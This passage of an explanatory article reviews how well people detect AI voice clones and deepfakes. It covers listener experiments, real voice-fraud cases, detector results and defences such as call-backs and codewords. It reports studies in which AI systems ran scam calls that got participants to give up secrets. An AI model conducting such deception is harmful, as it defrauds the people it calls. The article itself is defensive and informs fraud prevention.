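*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports an experiment in which people did somewhat better with clones from the same tool. The 300 listeners labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices correctly, a d′ of roughly 0.7. One likely reason for the difference is that Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from all their clips, real and cloned, while Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in. Every listener correctly judged six of Barrington and colleagues' recordings, all of real people with audible mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of "um"s.

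Five of those six speakers were talking freely rather than reading a script. Longer and unscripted clips were generally easier to judge, although Barrington and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two effects. The UCL clips were short and scripted, so listeners had few of these clues.

Barrington and colleagues also tested whether people mistake a clone for the person it copies. They played pairs of clips with different words to 304 other people, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some of the voices might be AI-generated. The typical listener answered "same person" for all the pairs of clips from one real person, 83% of the pairs with a person and their clone, and 11% of the pairs with two similar-sounding people.

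*VIPBench* (2026) gives a lower figure. Its 1,290 listeners mistook a clone for the original speaker 59% of the time, more than twice as often as they mistook a different real speaker for that person (26%). Mai and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure this kind of deception, because every participant heard only one woman's voice and imitations of it.

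## What the results mean for fraud

Mai and colleagues wrote about voices because criminals had reportedly begun to clone them, and Bray and colleagues were concerned about dating scams, among other crimes. Neither team staged a fraud, so a victim's chance of spotting a deepfake may differ from the percentages they reported.

### The frauds the researchers had in mind

In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he did. He had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had refunded the money, then a third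 time to ask for another payment. The executive didn't pay, because two clues unrelated to the voice had made him suspicious. The refund hadn't arrived when it should have, and the third call came from an Austrian number.

The evidence that AI produced the voice is thin. It comes from the company's insurer, whose fraud expert believed the criminals had used commercial software. He had tried such a product on his own voice. Investigators had identified no suspects, so the voice may have been a talented human mimic's.

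Mai and colleagues' other case needs correcting. They write that a bank manager in Hong Kong received a request for $35 million in 2020 and transferred $400,000 before he realised that something was wrong. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the US court filing, which describes him as the victim company's branch manager. He followed the instructions to transfer $35 million. The smaller figure, about $416,000, is the part that investigators traced to two American accounts. The branch was in Hong Kong and belonged to a Japanese company, but the United Arab Emirates ran the investigation. The fraudsters backed up the cloned voice with emails that seemed to come from the director and from a lawyer handling an acquisition.

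Bray and colleagues expected criminals to use generated faces on fake dating profiles, and perhaps to open accounts at online banks that check identity from uploaded images. A generated face suits a dating scam because no real person will complain that it is theirs. But someone who could spot every generated face would still be vulnerable to the older version of the scam, which uses photographs stolen from a real person.

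### A missed fake is not yet a successful fraud

Listeners missed 27% of the fake voices in the single-item task. The share of scam calls that succeed could be higher or lower than that, because some differences between a victim's situation and a participant's make a scam more likely to succeed, and others make it less likely.

Fraud victims are not warned to listen for a fake voice, and even those who notice something wrong may go along with it. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) describes an experiment in which people took part in an interview where one interviewer's voice was synthetic. The voice was not very good, and the researchers had led people to expect poor sound. Nobody showed any suspicion during the interview. Afterwards, one participant called it "very obviously a fake voice" but had decided to keep quiet, and another had found it odd but trusted the people running the study.

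Fortune (2024) reported that an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

The UCL participants also heard clean recordings of a stranger, whereas a fraud victim may hear an imitation of someone they know, over a phone line that removes the highest frequencies and possibly some of the imitation's flaws. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a study of seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person received a scam call in the other's cloned voice that appeared to come from the other's number. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive, but 14 volunteers are too few to estimate a success rate.

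However, people can believe a voice is real and still refuse the caller's request. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Across five AI scams, 16.5% said they would or might. This rose to 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress, and the odds of complying were about five times as high as when the caller posed as a credit card company. The question was hypothetical and the figures include people who were unsure, so they don't measure how many would actually pay.

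A caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the caller sounded. People labelled about 70% of the AI voices as AI, close to the UCL hit rate, but recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. They probably labelled many of the AI voices correctly because they were suspicious of callers in general.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) measured what people did on live calls. ("Vishing" is fraud by telephone or voice message in which the caller poses as someone else.) In the experiment, 240 people played employees of an invented company and took a call from an AI system that tried to obtain the company's secrets. Overall, 52% gave up sensitive information, including 77% of those who had received no warning. The information was fictitious, so participants had nothing of their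 own to lose, and real employees might be more careful.

*Can You Tell It's AI?*, published in February 2026, is too small to settle much compared with these two studies. Its 22 participants heard 16 scam-call openings of 10 to 15 seconds each and labelled 37.5% correctly. They could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. The researchers call the result worse than chance because they compare it with 50%, which is the wrong benchmark. The clips came from only two human speakers and two AI voices, so one human who read stiffly could have shifted the result considerably. The researchers also cite Mai and colleagues as finding that accuracy "approaches chance levels", which is an easy misreading of the 52.31% figure.

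All 16 of those clips were scams, including the eight with human voices, so a participant who correctly recognised a human speaker was still listening to a fraudster's script.

### Most alarms would be false

Half of the UCL clips were deepfakes, but the share among phone calls is surely tiny, so suspicion of a call is much more likely to be mistaken. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 1,000 has a fake voice, and that someone judges her calls as the UCL participants judged clips, flagging 73% of fakes and 32% of real voices. Out of 100,000 calls, she would flag 73 of the 100 fakes and about 32,000 of the 99,900 real ones, so only about one flag in 440 would be right.

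When she flags a call, the chance that it is fake rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 440. But her flags would be right more often than wrong only if at least about 31% of all her calls were fake.

Nobody would keep treating a third of their callers as impostors. If a listener flagged only 1% of real callers, with the same ability to tell real voices from fake ones (a d′ of 1.07), she would catch about 10% of the fakes. Even then, only about one in 100 of the callers she flagged would be fake.

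The caller's request is a better guide than how the voice sounds. Suppose one in ten calls demanding an urgent payment is fake (again an invented number). At the original UCL rates, if such a call sounds fake to her, there is about a 20% chance that it is. If it sounds real, there is still about a 4% chance that it is fake, which is far too high for sending someone her savings.

### Software and crowds

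Mai and colleagues thought that better software would have to make up for people's weaknesses, but the software they tested gave inconsistent results. They used standard neural networks trained on labelled examples of real and fake speech. One set, trained on recordings and VITS fakes of the same two women the participants heard, separated the test clips perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. The other set, trained on different collections of speech, had an AUROC of 25.31%.

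That is much worse than guessing. Mai and colleagues explain that these networks often misclassified real clips as fake, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that gave every clip the same high "fake" score would have an AUROC of 50%. To get 25%, the networks must have given the real clip the higher "fake" score in about three out of four pairs. Reversing their scores would produce an AUROC of about 75%, as good as the human listeners, but a user with an unfamiliar recording can't know that the scores need reversing.

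The perfect score is also a poor guide to fraud, because a detector on a victim's phone would rarely have been trained on both the voice and the output of the program that cloned it.

Pooling listeners' judgements worked nearly as well as the best software. Mai and colleagues averaged the confidence-weighted scores for each clip and got an AUROC of 95.51% for listeners without familiarisation and 94.04% for those with it. Each average covered roughly 12 to 14 people.

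Pooling judgments works because people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. With 13 people, it is right about 94% of the time.

Taking a majority vote lowers accuracy when most people make the same mistake. In the face experiment, accuracy on the hardest picture was 30%. If 13 people each had a 30% chance of being right about it, their majority would be right only 6% of the time. Most answers were wrong for about one face in five, so a crowd would probably have misjudged many of those faces. Few of the voice clips can have been so misleading, or the pooled scores would have been lower.

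Mai and colleagues suggest adding audio to fact-checking tools. A panel of listeners would suit a suspect recording of a politician, but it can't help someone on the phone, who is listening alone, has to answer within seconds and probably has no recording to share.

### Is it unrealistic to improve people's hearing?

Mai and colleagues call attempts to improve human detection "unrealistic". Players of the 2021 online game improved with feedback, which is evidence that this claim is too strong. However, those players had chosen to keep playing, and they may have learned the quirks of the game's synthesis systems, of which there were only 13.

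Labels alone seem to help less than feedback. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, 30 Mandarin speakers barely improved at telling human speech from AI speech after listening to about 12 minutes of stories labelled as human or AI. They judged 297 sentences before listening and another 297 afterwards.

Calling training "unrealistic" therefore seems about right for the general public but too strong for, say, a bank's call-centre staff. An employer could train them with feedback and repeat the training when new voices appear, though it would need to check that they were getting better at spotting fakes and not just flagging more customers.

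Neil Kirk of Abertay University tested a much cheaper measure, short messages that a bank could put in a fraud alert. His study, *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in MINDSET*, appeared in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in January 2026. MINDSET is his acronym for the expectation that technology can't handle regional or minority speech, which may lead people to assume that a voice with a local accent is human. Across two experiments with 150 people each, a message about AI's ability to reproduce Scottish accents made listeners less inclined to answer "human", but a plain warning did not.

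According to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, the messages made people more suspicious but no better at telling AI voices from human ones. The written advice in the face experiment also mostly made people more suspicious. The university still presents such education as the most effective way to protect people from AI voice scams. That claim goes well beyond the experiments, which tested how people label voices.

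Extra suspicion may still be worth having, depending on what people do with it. A mother who mistakes her daughter's real call about a car crash for a fake will lose only a minute if she can ring her back, but will abandon her daughter if all she can do is hang up.

### Checks that work however good the voice is

To call back safely, the person hangs up and dials a number they already had, from their contacts, a staff directory or the back of a bank card. A fraudster can fake the number shown on the victim's screen, but a call to that number should reach its real owner. The check works regardless of how good the clone is, and it works just as well against a human mimic.

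The victim has to choose the channel used to verify a request. In the 2020 case, the fraudsters sent the branch manager emails that supported their phone call. The victim also has to check before paying. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by checking with the company, but only after he had made all 15 transfers.

Families can agree on a codeword to guard against fake family emergencies. A voice clone copies how someone sounds, so it doesn't give the fraudster a secret that the person has never said in public. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no other immediate defence, but there were only 14 of them, and a frightened parent might forget to ask for the word.

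Figueiredo and colleagues' role-play provides better evidence that people can resist fraud without detecting a fake. They gave some groups progressively more explicit warnings about the risks of vishing, and the share who gave up sensitive information fell from 77% with no warning to 33% with the strongest. The effect was much larger than any the UCL teams got from teaching people about flaws in faces or voices, although the outcomes aren't directly comparable. Even the strongest warning didn't protect everyone, but a company can rely less on individual judgement by requiring a call-back for every large or unusual payment, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

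### What British victims report

In the year to March 2026, 956 fraud victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before, according to the City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, and the average loss per report rose from about £6,200 to £10,000.

Investment fraud accounted for the largest share of these reports. Victims typically saw a generated video in which a celebrity or other trusted figure appeared to endorse an investment. The UCL experiments used no video, so they don't measure how well people resist such endorsements.

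The figures are a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI, because they depend on victims noticing it. Victims may miss a cloned voice or mistake a human mimic for one. Phone fraud victims who judged callers' voices as accurately as the UCL participants judged clips would blame AI in 32% of cases even if no criminal had used it, and in only 73% if every criminal had. Publicity about deepfakes could also increase the number of reports even if criminals did nothing differently.

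Survey figures are very different. Abertay University cites a Starling Bank survey in which 28% of UK adults, which would be roughly 15 million people, said they had been targeted by voice-cloning scams. Most attempts fail and many victims never go to the police, but the people surveyed were also guessing whether a voice was fake.

Some victims told the police they believed criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security. In such cases the customer never hears the fake voice, so the bank has to detect it.
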